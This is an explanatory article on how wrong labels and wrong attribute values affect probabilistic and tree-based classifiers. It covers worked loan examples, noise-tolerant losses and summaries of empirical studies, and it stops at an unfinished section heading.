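# How well regularised probabilistic classifiers withstand label and attribute noise: the empirical evidence

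## What are label noise and attribute noise, and which classifiers are compared?

In classification, a program learns from past examples to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default, or honest and fraudulent phone calls. The examples usually come as a table in which each row describes one case. Most columns hold the case's attributes (the input variables), and one holds its class, also called its label. A learning algorithm uses the table to produce a classifier, a rule that assigns a class, and usually a probability, to any new row. Real tables contain mistakes, and the same mistakes harm some classifiers far more than others. Since the 1980s researchers have measured this difference by deliberately corrupting tables, training classifiers on the corrupted copies and comparing their scores.

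Six invented loan records are enough to show the two kinds of mistake.

| Loan | Monthly income (€) | Missed payments before | Owns a home | Recorded class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | no | yes | repaid |
| B | 2,900 | no | yes | repaid |
| C | 1,400 | yes | no | defaulted |
| D | 3,100 | no | no | defaulted |
| E | 28,000 | no | yes | repaid |
| F | 1,600 | yes | no | defaulted |

Label noise (or class noise) is an error in the class recorded for an example. The borrower behind loan D repaid in full, but a clerk ticked the wrong box. Attribute noise (or feature noise) is an error in the recorded value of an input variable. Loan E has the right class, but the borrower earns €2,800 a month and somebody typed an extra zero. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, an online guide by a research group at the University of Granada, also counts missing values as attribute noise, though a missing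 value is visible in the table, unlike the error in loan D.

Real loan data also contain errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) holds 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, 700 good and 300 bad, with 20 attributes each. It was created because the widely used earlier version of the data suffers from "severe errors in the coding information". Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, cite estimates of around five percent encoding errors in real databases. They trace wrong labels to insufficient information, experts who make mistakes or disagree, and encoding faults. Where people enter the data by hand, attributes probably contain more errors than labels, because, as Yang, Wu and Zhu (2004) point out, those people know the class is the important value and take more care over it.

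### Where wrong labels fall

Label noise is measured by the flip rate ρ, the probability that a label changes to a wrong one. Frénay and Kabán sort label noise by what ρ depends on.

Label noise is completely at random when the probability ρ of a wrong label depends on neither the example's attributes nor its true class. The clerk's slip is an example, since it is equally likely for rich and poor borrowers and for good and bad loans. This is also called symmetric noise, and in a two-class problem it doesn't change the best possible decision for any example as long as ρ is below one half.

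The flip rate may instead depend on the true class. Suppose the bank records a loan as good until the borrower stops paying. Some loans that will default are then labelled good, but no good loan is labelled a default. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of learning from partly labelled tables, describes this extreme case as one-sided noise. Fraud data are similar. In *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020) describe telephone records in which undetected fraud is labelled as normal traffic.

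In the most general case, ρ depends on the whole example, including its attributes. A borrower who repaid late after renegotiating the terms is harder to classify than one who paid every month, and two clerks may well disagree on the label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) illustrates the distinction with crowd workers. Their random slips are noise completely at random, while their errors on pictures or texts that are hard for anyone depend on the example.

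Researchers abbreviate the three patterns as NCAR (noisy completely at random), NAR (noisy at random) and NNAR (noisy not at random), by analogy with missing data. The names are misleading, since noise "at random" depends on the class, and not all authors use them the same way. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) classifies noise that varies with the attributes as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for corruption that an adversary chooses.

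### How experimenters add noise

Few real tables come with a record of which entries are wrong, so experimenters take an ordinary table, treat it as clean, and corrupt it themselves. Their methods differ, so "20% noise" in one paper may be half as much noise as in another.

The main risk is confusing flipped labels with replaced ones. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, flipped a fixed fraction of the labels, drawing each new label from the incorrect ones. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, replaced each value with probability n percent, drawing at random from all possible values, so the true one could come back. With C classes, replacing a fraction p of the labels makes p(C − 1)/C of all labels wrong. Replacing 50% therefore makes 25% wrong with two classes and 45% wrong with ten. Baygorrea and Gomes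 (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, apply both methods to images of handwritten digits, which have ten classes.

Quinlan replaced values at random instead of flipping them because flipping every value of a two-valued variable loses no information, whereas replacing every value at random loses all of it. In a two-class problem, noise is therefore most harmful at a rate of 50% with flipping and 100% with replacement.

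Other recipes include smaller adjustments that are easy to miss. Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, changed labels only in the majority class. In their example of 20 records of one class and 10 of the other, a noise level of 10% alters about two of the 30 labels, or 7%. Le Baher and colleagues scaled the noise to the rarer class, flipping a share of labels equal to ρ times that class's share of the table. With 25% minority examples, ρ = 0.5 means flipping 12.5% of the labels. On their most lopsided dataset, where the minority makes up 1.8%, even ρ = 1 flips fewer than two labels in a hundred. At ρ = 1, however, half of the minority labels are wrong, because as many majority examples are mislabelled as minority as there are true minority examples left.

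SCI2S describes two schemes for attribute noise. The uniform scheme picks x% of the rows for each attribute and replaces the value with a random one from that attribute's range. The Gaussian scheme adds a random amount to the old value, with a standard deviation of one fifth of the range. Both schemes treat each column separately, so the expected number of corrupted values per row grows with the number of columns. At a level of 10% in a table with 20 attributes, about 88% of the rows receive at least one overwritten value (1 − 0.9²⁰), while 10% label noise affects only 10% of the rows.

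Measured accuracy also depends on whether the test data are clean. Le Baher and colleagues corrupted only the training labels. Dietterich added noise before splitting the data, so some test labels were also wrong, and with 20% of them wrong even a perfect classifier would score about 80%. Quinlan corrupted his test objects too.

### The classifiers

Naive Bayes multiplies one probability per attribute, as if the attributes were independent of one another within each class. For a record x with attribute values x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of class j is

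$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{P(j)\prod_f P(x_f \mid j)^{w_f}}{\sum_k P(k)\prod_f P(x_f \mid k)^{w_f}}$$

In plain naive Bayes, every weight w equals 1. Selective naive Bayes uses only some of the attributes, or gives each a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 removes the attribute, because anything to the power 0 is 1. Le Baher and colleagues tested Khiops, a selective naive Bayes classifier from the telecom company Orange.

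The loan table, without income, can serve as an example. A new applicant has no missed payments and no home. Three of the six recorded labels are "repaid". All three of those borrowers had no missed payments and none lacked a home. Adding one to every count to avoid zeros gives 4/5 and 1/5, so the score for "repaid" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. Among the three recorded defaulters, one had no missed payments and all lacked a home, so the score for "default" is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability of default is 0.16/(0.08 + 0.16), or 67%. With loan D labelled correctly, it is 25%.

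A decision tree splits the table on one attribute, then splits each part again, until all or nearly all the rows in each part have the same class. At each step the algorithm chooses the attribute that gives the most information about the class. C4.5, Quinlan's later tree program, is the standard version in the older experiments. With the labels as recorded, home ownership separates the six loans perfectly, so the tree splits on that. If loan D's label is corrected, missed payments separate the loans perfectly and home ownership no longer does, so the tree splits on missed payments instead. Statisticians call a learner unstable when a change as small as one label can change the model.

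The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training table instead of building a model. It gives a new record the class of the most similar stored record, or the majority class among the k most similar. Nettleton and colleagues used k = 1, so a new record that most resembles loan D gets D's label, even if that label is wrong.

In their linear forms, support vector machines and logistic regression both use a flat boundary between two classes. A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest training points, called support vectors, which alone determine its position. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum s of the attributes, with weights chosen to make the recorded labels most probable, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

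The remaining methods are ensembles, which train a simple model (the base learner, nearly always a tree) many times and combine the results. In bagging, each tree is trained on its own sample of the table's rows. The sample is as large as the table but drawn with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and about 37% are left out. The trees then vote. Dietterich explains that bagging needs an unstable base learner, because otherwise all the trees would be alike. A random forest adds more variety to bagging by choosing each split from only a random handful of the attributes.

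Boosting trains its base learners in sequence, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong. AdaBoost, the classic form, gives every training record an equal weight at the start. After each round it adds up the weights of the misclassified records and calls the sum ε. It then multiplies the weight of every correctly classified record by ε/(1 − ε) and rescales all the weights to add up to one. In the final vote each learner has weight log((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate learners count for more. With ten records and one mistake in the first round, ε is 0.1 and the nine correct records shrink to a ninth of their weight. After rescaling, the misclassified record has half of the total weight. If that record is like loan D, the next learner trains with half of the weight on a clerk's error, which is the usual explanation for AdaBoost's reputation for handling noisy labels badly.

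Gradient boosting also builds its trees in sequence, but without the weights. It adds up the trees' outputs, and each new tree fits the errors of the sum so far. If the current model gives loan D a 10% probability of default and the label is "defaulted", the next tree fits an error of 0.9 on that record. XGBoost is a widely used implementation.

### Regularisation, averaging and the scores

A flexible model can fit its training table so closely that it reproduces even the wrong labels. Regularisation is any penalty, prior or limit that keeps a model from fitting that closely. The "add one" in the naive Bayes example is a mild form of it. No recorded repayer lacked a home, so without the "add one" the score for "repaid" would be zero and the classifier would be certain that the applicant will default. Linear models usually have a penalty on the squares of their weights. Pruning a tree removes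 branches supported by too little evidence. XGBoost penalises the outputs of its trees and shrinks each tree's contribution by a learning rate, which Le Baher and colleagues set to 0.3.

Model averaging combines the predictions of many models instead of keeping the best one. Bagging is the crudest form, with one vote for each tree. Bayesian averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. For selective naive Bayes, a single model with fractional attribute weights can replace a large number of models that each use a different subset of the attributes.

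Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right. It is a poor score when one class is much more common than the other. On the South German loans, a rule that always predicts "good" is 70% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, which gives the same rule 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks examples, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter receives a higher default score than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

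To isolate the effect of noise, Le Baher and colleagues measure retained performance, which is a classifier's score after training on noisy data divided by its score after training on clean data. A classifier whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.72 retains 90%. A classifier that guesses at random retains 100%, because its AUC is 0.5 with or without noise. For the same reason, SCI2S warns that a robust classifier is not necessarily a good one.

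Older comparisons often report win-loss-tie counts. A count of 4-2-3 over nine datasets means the first method did better on four, worse on two and about the same on three. A statistical test determines what counts as a win. Dietterich used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine, and he called a difference real when its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. He warned that the test finds differences too often, so his ties are more trustworthy than his wins.

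## What do wrong labels do to what a classifier learns?

Suppose a fraction p of loan applicants with a particular set of attributes repay (class 1) and the rest default (class 0). With clean labels and enough data, a classifier would learn p and make the fewest errors by predicting repayment whenever p is above one half.

Now let a clerk flip each label with probability ρ. A record can carry the label "repaid" because the borrower repaid and the clerk got it right, which has probability p(1 − ρ), or because the borrower defaulted and the clerk slipped, which has probability (1 − p)ρ. The classifier learns the sum of the two instead of p:

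$$\tilde p = p(1-\rho) + (1-p)\rho = (1-2\rho)\,p + \rho$$

Symmetric noise flips each label with probability ρ, which changes a class probability p to p̃, where p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½). Every probability's distance from one half therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ρ, and no probability crosses one half while ρ is below 0.5. At ρ = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so 0.90 becomes 0.74 and 0.55 becomes 0.53. At ρ = 0.5 every probability becomes 0.5 and the labels carry no information about the class; above 0.5, every decision reverses.

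When labels in both classes are flipped at random at a rate ρ below 0.5, decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but the probabilities are wrong. A bank that lends only when the estimated chance of repayment exceeds 0.8 would lend to nobody at ρ = 0.2, because the probability learned from the noisy labels, p̃, never rises above 0.8. If the bank knows ρ, it can recover the clean-label probability with p = (p̃ − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), or move its cut-off to 0.68. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, so with unlimited data the AUC on clean test labels stays the same.

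Error rates follow the same formula. Diochnos gives the version that goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in which a classifier with true error ε disagrees with noisy labels at a rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)ε. At ρ = 0.2, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with the noisy labels 23% and 26% of the time. The better classifier still has the lower rate, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) conclude in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that, under symmetric noise, a researcher can therefore choose settings such as the number of neighbours by cross-validation on the noisy labels, with no correction.

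### The cost in data

The weaker signal takes more examples to detect. For applicants with p = 0.55, a classifier that decides by the majority label among similar past applicants needs about 270 clean labels to have a 95% chance of deciding correctly. At ρ = 0.2 it needs about 750, or 2.8 times as many. The random error of an average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so a gap 0.6 times as wide needs 1/0.6² = 2.8 times the data. In general the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at ρ = 0.1, 6.25 at ρ = 0.3 and 25 at ρ = 0.4.

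The same factor appears in a guarantee that Diochnos proves for a learner choosing among N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. Let the learner take the candidate that disagrees least often with the noisy labels. Its true error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 candidates, ε and δ both at 0.05, and ρ = 0.2, the bound comes to about 23,500 examples. That many is enough, but a particular learner may need far fewer. The multiplier of 2.8 also applies only when the two classes are almost equally likely. At p = 0.90, a majority of three clean labels is right more than 95% of the time. With noise, it takes eleven labels to reach 95%, which is nearly four times as many but still very few.

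### When the errors run one way

Unequal flip rates move the decision boundary. Let ρ₀ be the probability that a true 0 becomes a 1, and ρ₁ the probability that a true 1 becomes a 0. Cannings and colleagues give the probability of a recorded 1 as p̃ = p(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p)ρ₀, where p is the probability of a true 1. If a bank records 30% of its defaults as repaid and makes no errors the other way, then p̃ = 0.3 + 0.7p. A cut-off of 0.5 on this noisy probability corresponds to p = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29. The bank will wrongly approve every applicant whose chance of repaying is between 29% and 50%, and more data will only bring the classifier closer to this wrong cut-off.

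Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, call such cases totally misled, and prove that a nearest-neighbour vote among enough neighbours still gets the other cases right. They correct for this by moving the cut-off, here to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so their method predicts default when the noisy share of "repaid" neighbours is between 0.5 and 0.65. The method estimates the flip rates it needs from the noisy table itself.

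In fraud detection the shift is in the opposite direction. If 30% of frauds go unnoticed and are labelled normal, the noisy probability of fraud is 0.7 times the true one, and a cut-off of 0.5 catches only cases whose true probability exceeds 0.71. In both examples p̃ still rises with p, so the ranking doesn't change. One-sided noise can therefore greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy while hardly reducing its AUC.

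Noise that depends on the attributes is not always harmful. If both classes have the same flip rate at each point, and the rate is always below one half, the best decision stays the same even when the rate differs from point to point. Errors can even help when they favour the likelier class. For example, if a doctor tends to label borderline tumours with the likelier diagnosis, the labels vary less than the truth does, which makes the boundary easier to find. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with five attributes, Cannings and colleagues calculate that 10% symmetric noise multiplies the excess error (the error above the best achievable) by 1.22 in large samples. Noise with the same 10% rate at the boundary, but leaning steeply towards the likelier class, multiplies it by 0.92.

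### Why flexible models still copy the errors

So far the classifier has had unlimited data and has averaged over it. A flexible model on a finite table may not average at all. Take two well-separated classes, so that all the neighbours of a new record truly belong to its class, and let each neighbour's label be wrong with probability ρ. A single nearest neighbour is then wrong exactly as often as its label. A vote fails only if more than half of the labels are wrong:

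| Neighbours voting | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% |

More training data does not protect a one-nearest-neighbour classifier from label noise. Gao and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, its error tends to the noise rate ρ when the classes are cleanly separated. If the best possible error is 5% and ρ is 0.2, its error ends up between 23% and 26%. Nettleton and colleagues used k = 1, so they tested the nearest-neighbour setting with the least protection against label noise.

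A decision tree grown until every leaf is pure behaves much like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, since it will create a leaf for a single mislabelled loan. If each leaf must hold at least fifteen records, predictions again depend on a vote among them. Regularisation helps against wrong labels mainly by making a model average over many records.

Averaging over more neighbours blurs the class boundary, because a wider neighbourhood reaches into the other class. Cannings and colleagues split the nearest-neighbour classifier's excess error into a part due to random variation in the labels and a part due to this blurring. Symmetric noise at rate ρ multiplies the random part by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and leaves the blurring part unchanged, so the best number of neighbours, k, goes up. With five attributes and ρ = 0.2, the best k rises by a factor of about 1.8 and the excess error by a factor of about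 1.6. Cannings and colleagues attribute earlier reports of nearest neighbours doing badly under noise to small datasets and small values of k.

Label noise causes a different problem for rigid models such as linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve of the same shape to each class and puts a flat boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues simulated data with 90% of records in one class, 10% in the other and ρ = 0.3. As the number of records grew, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine got close to the best possible error of 7.0%, but linear discriminant analysis did not. In this simulation, 27% of all records are common-class cases wrongly labelled as rare and 7% are rare cases labelled correctly, so about four in five records labelled rare are mislabelled. Linear discriminant analysis fits one bell curve to this mixture. Its boundary keeps the right direction but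 ends up in the wrong place, except by coincidence or when the two classes are equally common.

Naive Bayes also describes each class by the records that carry its label, and it can go wrong even when the classes are the same size. Suppose one attribute indicates the right class 99% of the time, three others do so 70% of the time, and all four are independent within each class. Naive Bayes weights each attribute by the logarithm of its odds and adds the weights up. With clean labels the strong attribute has a weight of 4.6 and each weak one 0.85, so the strong one always decides the prediction and the error is 1%. At ρ = 0.2 the strong attribute agrees with the recorded label only 79.4% of the time and its weight falls to 1.35, while each weak one agrees 62% of the time and has a weight of 0.49. The three weak attributes now outweigh the strong one when they all disagree with it, and the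 error is 3.3% however many records there are. This happens because a wrong label affects all four attributes at once, so they are no longer independent within the recorded classes.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Many classifiers, including support vector machines, logistic regression and AdaBoost, minimise an average penalty called a loss. The label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the classifier's score f is its prediction, so m = yf is positive when the prediction is right. The 0–1 loss counts errors but is hard to minimise, so practical methods replace it with a smoother loss. This loss is usually convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a computer can minimise it without getting stuck at a point that isn't the lowest.

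In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising its population average (the risk) on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate on clean data as minimising it on clean labels. The 0–1 loss is noise-tolerant under symmetric noise because such noise preserves the ranking of classifiers by error rate. The squared loss is also noise-tolerant under symmetric noise for linear classifiers, because the noise multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ρ, which does not change the sign of the score. The losses used in AdaBoost, logistic regression and support vector machines are not noise-tolerant.

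An example with three points on a line shows the failure. Points at 5 and 10 belong to the negative class, a point at 11 belongs to the positive class, and the classifier learns only a threshold. With clean labels, the exponential loss used in AdaBoost puts the threshold at 10.5. When each label is flipped with probability ρ = 0.3, the threshold moves to 8.3 and the point at 10 is misclassified. The point at 5 causes this shift. It lies far on the negative side, so its exponential loss is very large when its label is flipped, and lowering the threshold reduces that loss.

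Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a general condition that rules this out. The losses for the two possible labels must add up to a constant, whatever the score:

$$L(f,+1) + L(f,-1) = K$$

With probability 1 − ρ the training label is correct and the loss is L, and with probability ρ the label is flipped and the loss is K − L. The expected loss is (1 − ρ)L + ρ(K − L) = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρK. Noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises it with or without noise.

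| Loss | Formula | Sum over the two labels | Tolerates symmetric noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 if m is negative, else 0 | 1 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(βm)) | 1 | yes |
| Ramp | max(0, 1 − βm) − max(0, −1 − βm) | 2 | yes |
| Probit | 1 − Φ(βm), with Φ the normal distribution function | 1 | yes |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2 + 2f² | for linear classifiers |
| Hinge (support vector machine) | max(0, 1 − m) | grows once f is beyond ±1 | no |
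| Log (logistic regression) | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | grows with the size of f | no |
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | e^(−m) | grows with the size of f | no |

In the middle rows, β sets how steep the loss is. The sigmoid, ramp and probit losses all flatten out, which limits how much a single mislabelled record can distort the classifier.

Real data may not meet the guarantee's assumptions. The guarantee covers the average over the whole population, and Ghosh and colleagues offer only a plausibility argument for finite samples. Flip rates must be below one half. If they vary from point to point, the theorem also requires that some classifier in the family make no errors on clean data and that β be large enough. When the minimum clean risk is a small ε instead of zero, training on noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most ε/(1 − 2ρ_max), where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. If ρ_max is 40%, this bound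 is 5ε. Apart from the squared loss, the tolerant losses in the table are not convex, so training may not find the best classifier.

If flip rates differ by class and are known, the learner can correct for them by multiplying the loss on every record labelled negative by (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ + ρ₁). In the bank's case, with ρ₀ = 0.3 and ρ₁ = 0, the multiplier is 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86. With the 0–1 loss, this is the same as moving the cut-off to 0.65.

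The tolerant losses held up better in experiments. On a breast cancer dataset with 40% symmetric noise, the support vector machine fell from 96.8% to 88.8%, the ramp loss from 97.7% to 93.2% and the 0–1 loss from 95.8% to 93.5%. The gap was much wider on an artificial dataset in which half of each class lay in a cluster far from the boundary, at unequal distances on the two sides. The support vector machine dropped to 77.8% with only 10% noise, while the sigmoid and ramp losses stayed above 96% even at 40%. Le Baher and colleagues later tried symmetric losses inside XGBoost, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) studies such losses for neural networks.

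Cannings and colleagues dispute the poor reputation of support vector machines. They prove that one with a flexible (Gaussian) kernel still reaches the best possible error under symmetric noise, with the same bound on its speed of convergence as on clean labels. This is compatible with Manwani and Sastry's finding because they tested linear machines with almost no penalty on the weights, and a linear model often cannot represent the shrunken probabilities that noise produces. In a checkerboard test by Ghosh and colleagues with 30% noise, the support vector machine scored 81% with a quadratic kernel and 94% with a Gaussian one.

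Regularisation can also help a rigid model withstand label noise. Long and Servedio proved that any amount of symmetric noise can reduce a linear model with a standard convex loss to random guessing. To get round this, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, removed the hinge loss's floor at zero, leaving 1 − m, where m is the margin. This "unhinged" loss sums to 2 over the two labels, and it is essentially the only convex loss that meets the symmetry condition. A classifier trained with it in effect compares a new record with the average record of each class. Symmetric noise moves those averages closer together but does not change the direction from one to the other.

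They then proved that a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty on its squared weights gives exactly the same classifier, and that logistic regression and similar methods approach it as the penalty grows. This protection can increase error when few labels are wrong. On one of their four benchmark datasets, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% at every flip rate from 0 to 0.2. The lightly regularised hinge loss had an error of 5% on clean labels and 21% at a flip rate of 0.2, the only rate at which the unhinged loss did better.

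Ghosh and colleagues suggest that their theorem partly explains why naive Bayes was the most robust method in the comparison by Nettleton and colleagues. The theorem seems to explain less than they suggest, because it covers classifiers that minimise the 0–1 loss. Naive Bayes instead multiplies estimated probabilities, and in the four-attribute example above it loses accuracy under symmetric noise even with unlimited data. If naive Bayes is robust in practice, that is probably because it estimates few quantities, each from many records.

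### Ignoring the noise

If symmetric noise preserves the best decision, perhaps a learner should ignore it. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) argue for ignoring noise with any number of classes, including noise that varies with the attributes. They measure how much signal remains at each point by the relative signal strength, which for two classes is (p̃ − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if noise has reversed the decision. Symmetric noise at ρ = 0.2 gives 0.6 everywhere. The bank's one-sided noise gives 2.2 at p = 0.6, 0.2 at p = 0.2, and zero between 0.29 and 0.5.

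Let ε be the share of cases whose signal strength is at most some level κ, and let n be the number of examples. According to the theorem, no method that uses only the noisy data can guarantee an expected excess error below about ε/2 (for two classes) plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n). A learner that ignores the noise and minimises its errors on the noisy labels achieves ε plus a term of nearly the same form, so it is close to optimal in the worst case.

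The result holds only if the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, the family is simple relative to the number of examples, and the learner actually minimises the 0–1 loss. It also covers only methods that use no outside knowledge, so a bank that knows it misses 30% of its defaults can still correct its cut-off.

Zhu and colleagues also identify the noise level at which ignoring the noise stops working. With K classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the noise does not change the best decision until a fraction (K − 1)/K of the labels is wrong, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that limit, the best decision is lost all at once. In their simulations, logistic regression on two classes and a small neural network on handwritten digits stayed near their best accuracy until the noise reached around 50% and 90% respectively, then collapsed.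 With a small table, accuracy would decline earlier and more gradually, since at ρ = 0.4 it already takes about 25 times as much data to choose between two almost equally likely classes. Wrong labels that favour one particular class can also do harm well below the limit.

The advice fails for large neural networks trained from scratch, which memorise the wrong labels much as a single nearest neighbour does. Zhu and colleagues instead used an image model trained without any labels to turn pictures into attributes, then fitted a plain logistic regression to those attributes and the noisy labels. They tested this on small photographs labelled by human annotators, whose mistakes are not symmetric. With a hundred classes, it reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best specialised method. On the worst set of ten-class labels, 40% of which were wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below a specialised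 method's 96.3%.

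## What do wrong attribute values do, and are wrong labels worse?

A wrong label can only do harm during training, because new cases arrive without labels. Wrong attribute values can affect both training and prediction, because the classifier also uses the attribute values of new cases. Errors can therefore occur in the training data, in the new cases or in both, and the effects differ. KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets*, a public benchmark collection, has a separate version of 19 datasets for each of these three situations, with noise levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20%.

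The six loans show why a wrong attribute value can matter more in a new application than in the training data. Once loan D has its correct label, a decision tree can separate repayers from defaulters by income alone. If the tree puts its cut-off halfway between the highest-earning defaulter (€1,600) and the lowest-earning repayer (€2,800), the cut-off is €2,200. The extra zero in loan E makes €2,900 the lowest repayer's income, which moves the cut-off only slightly, to €2,250. But if the same slip records a new applicant's income of €1,500 as €15,000, the tree classifies the applicant as a repayer instead of a defaulter.

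Loan E affects other classifiers more strongly. A naive Bayes classifier that fits a bell curve to the incomes in each class would estimate the average repayer's income at €9,300 instead of €3,000. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, loan E lies so far from every ordinary applicant that it has effectively no influence on their predictions. Wrong values can harm even a tree. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Impacts of Dirty Data* that wrong training values can lead the algorithm to split on a poor attribute, while a wrong value in a new record sends that record down the wrong branch.

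### One measurement, then two

Suppose a measurement x follows a bell curve with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with mean −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The best rule predicts the second class whenever x is above zero, and is wrong for 15.9% of cases. If the values of new cases then gain an independent random error with mean zero and variance 1, the variances add, so each curve has variance 2 and the two overlap more. The best cut-off is still zero, but the error rate rises to 24.0%. No algorithm or amount of training data can do better on these values, because the information is missing from the new cases themselves.

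If only the training values contain the error, the two bell curves widen but still cross at zero. With enough data, the algorithm therefore finds the right cut-off and misclassifies 15.9% of clean new cases. But its probabilities are too close to 50%. At x = 1, for example, it estimates a 73% probability for the second class, while the true probability is 88%.

The cut-off stays at zero only because the two classes are equally common. If the second class makes up 10% of cases, the best cut-off for clean values is 1.1, but training on noisy values gives 2.2, which raises the error on clean new cases from 7.0% to 8.9%.

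Noise in the training data can also distort the relative weights of attributes. If two such measurements are independent within each class and only the first receives the random error, the best rule gives them equal weight on clean data but gives the first half the weight of the second on noisy data.

| Where the first measurement is noisy | Weights learned | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 1 : 1 | 7.9% |
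| training table only | ½ : 1 | 9.0% |
| new cases only | 1 : 1 | 12.4% |
| both | ½ : 1 | 11.0% |

Noise in the new cases again does the most damage. But when the new cases are noisy, a classifier trained on clean data does worse than one trained on noisy data, because it gives the noisy first measurement too much weight. If both measurements were equally noisy, their weights would stay equal and training on clean data would do no harm.

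### Quinlan's trees

Quinlan found the same effect in 1986. His data described chess positions by 39 yes/no attributes, which gave 551 distinct descriptions. He pointed out that noise can give two objects identical descriptions but different classes, so that no tree can get both right. It can also make the tree grow extra branches to fit the errors. In a toy example with 14 objects, one wrong class increased the smallest tree that fits all the labels from 8 nodes to 12.

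To limit this growth, he allowed a split only when a chi-square test rejected, with very high confidence (such as 99%), the hypothesis that the attribute was irrelevant to the class. Otherwise the branch ended in a leaf with the majority class. He had also tried requiring a minimum information gain for each split, but a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant attributes also excluded useful ones.

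For each experiment he corrupted all 551 objects, built a tree from them, then corrupted the original objects afresh and used the tree to classify them. He repeated this twenty times and averaged the error rates. Because the test objects were the training objects with new errors, the experiment measures the damage from noise, not how well the tree handles unseen positions.

| Noise level | Most noise-sensitive attribute only | All 39 attributes | Class |
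|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| 60% | 9.4% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| 70% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 49.6% |

Noise in all attributes did more harm than noise in the class up to a noise level of 60%, and less from 70%. The error from attribute noise peaks near 40% and then falls because of the chi-square test. At middling levels, some attributes still pass the test, but the resulting tree is little better than random on freshly corrupted objects. The classes are split 74:26, so a tree that assigned them at random in those proportions would be wrong 38% of the time. At very high levels, no attribute passes and the tree always predicts the more common class, so the final error is about 26%, the share of the rarer class.

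The same reasoning explains his most surprising result. At higher noise levels, a correct tree built from clean data did worse on corrupted objects than a tree built from data as noisy as those objects. The correct tree still splits on values that have become nearly meaningless, whereas noise in the training data keeps the other tree from splitting on them. He concluded that removing errors from the training attributes is counterproductive if the same attributes will be very noisy in use.

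Missing values did less harm than wrong ones. With 10% of all values marked "unknown" in training and testing, the trees classified nearly 90% of the objects correctly. With 10% replaced at random, they classified 81% correctly, although half of the replacements happened to be right. The program can detect an unknown value, and his method then follows every branch at that split, weights each by how common its value is and adds up the results.

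### Does training noise have to match field noise?

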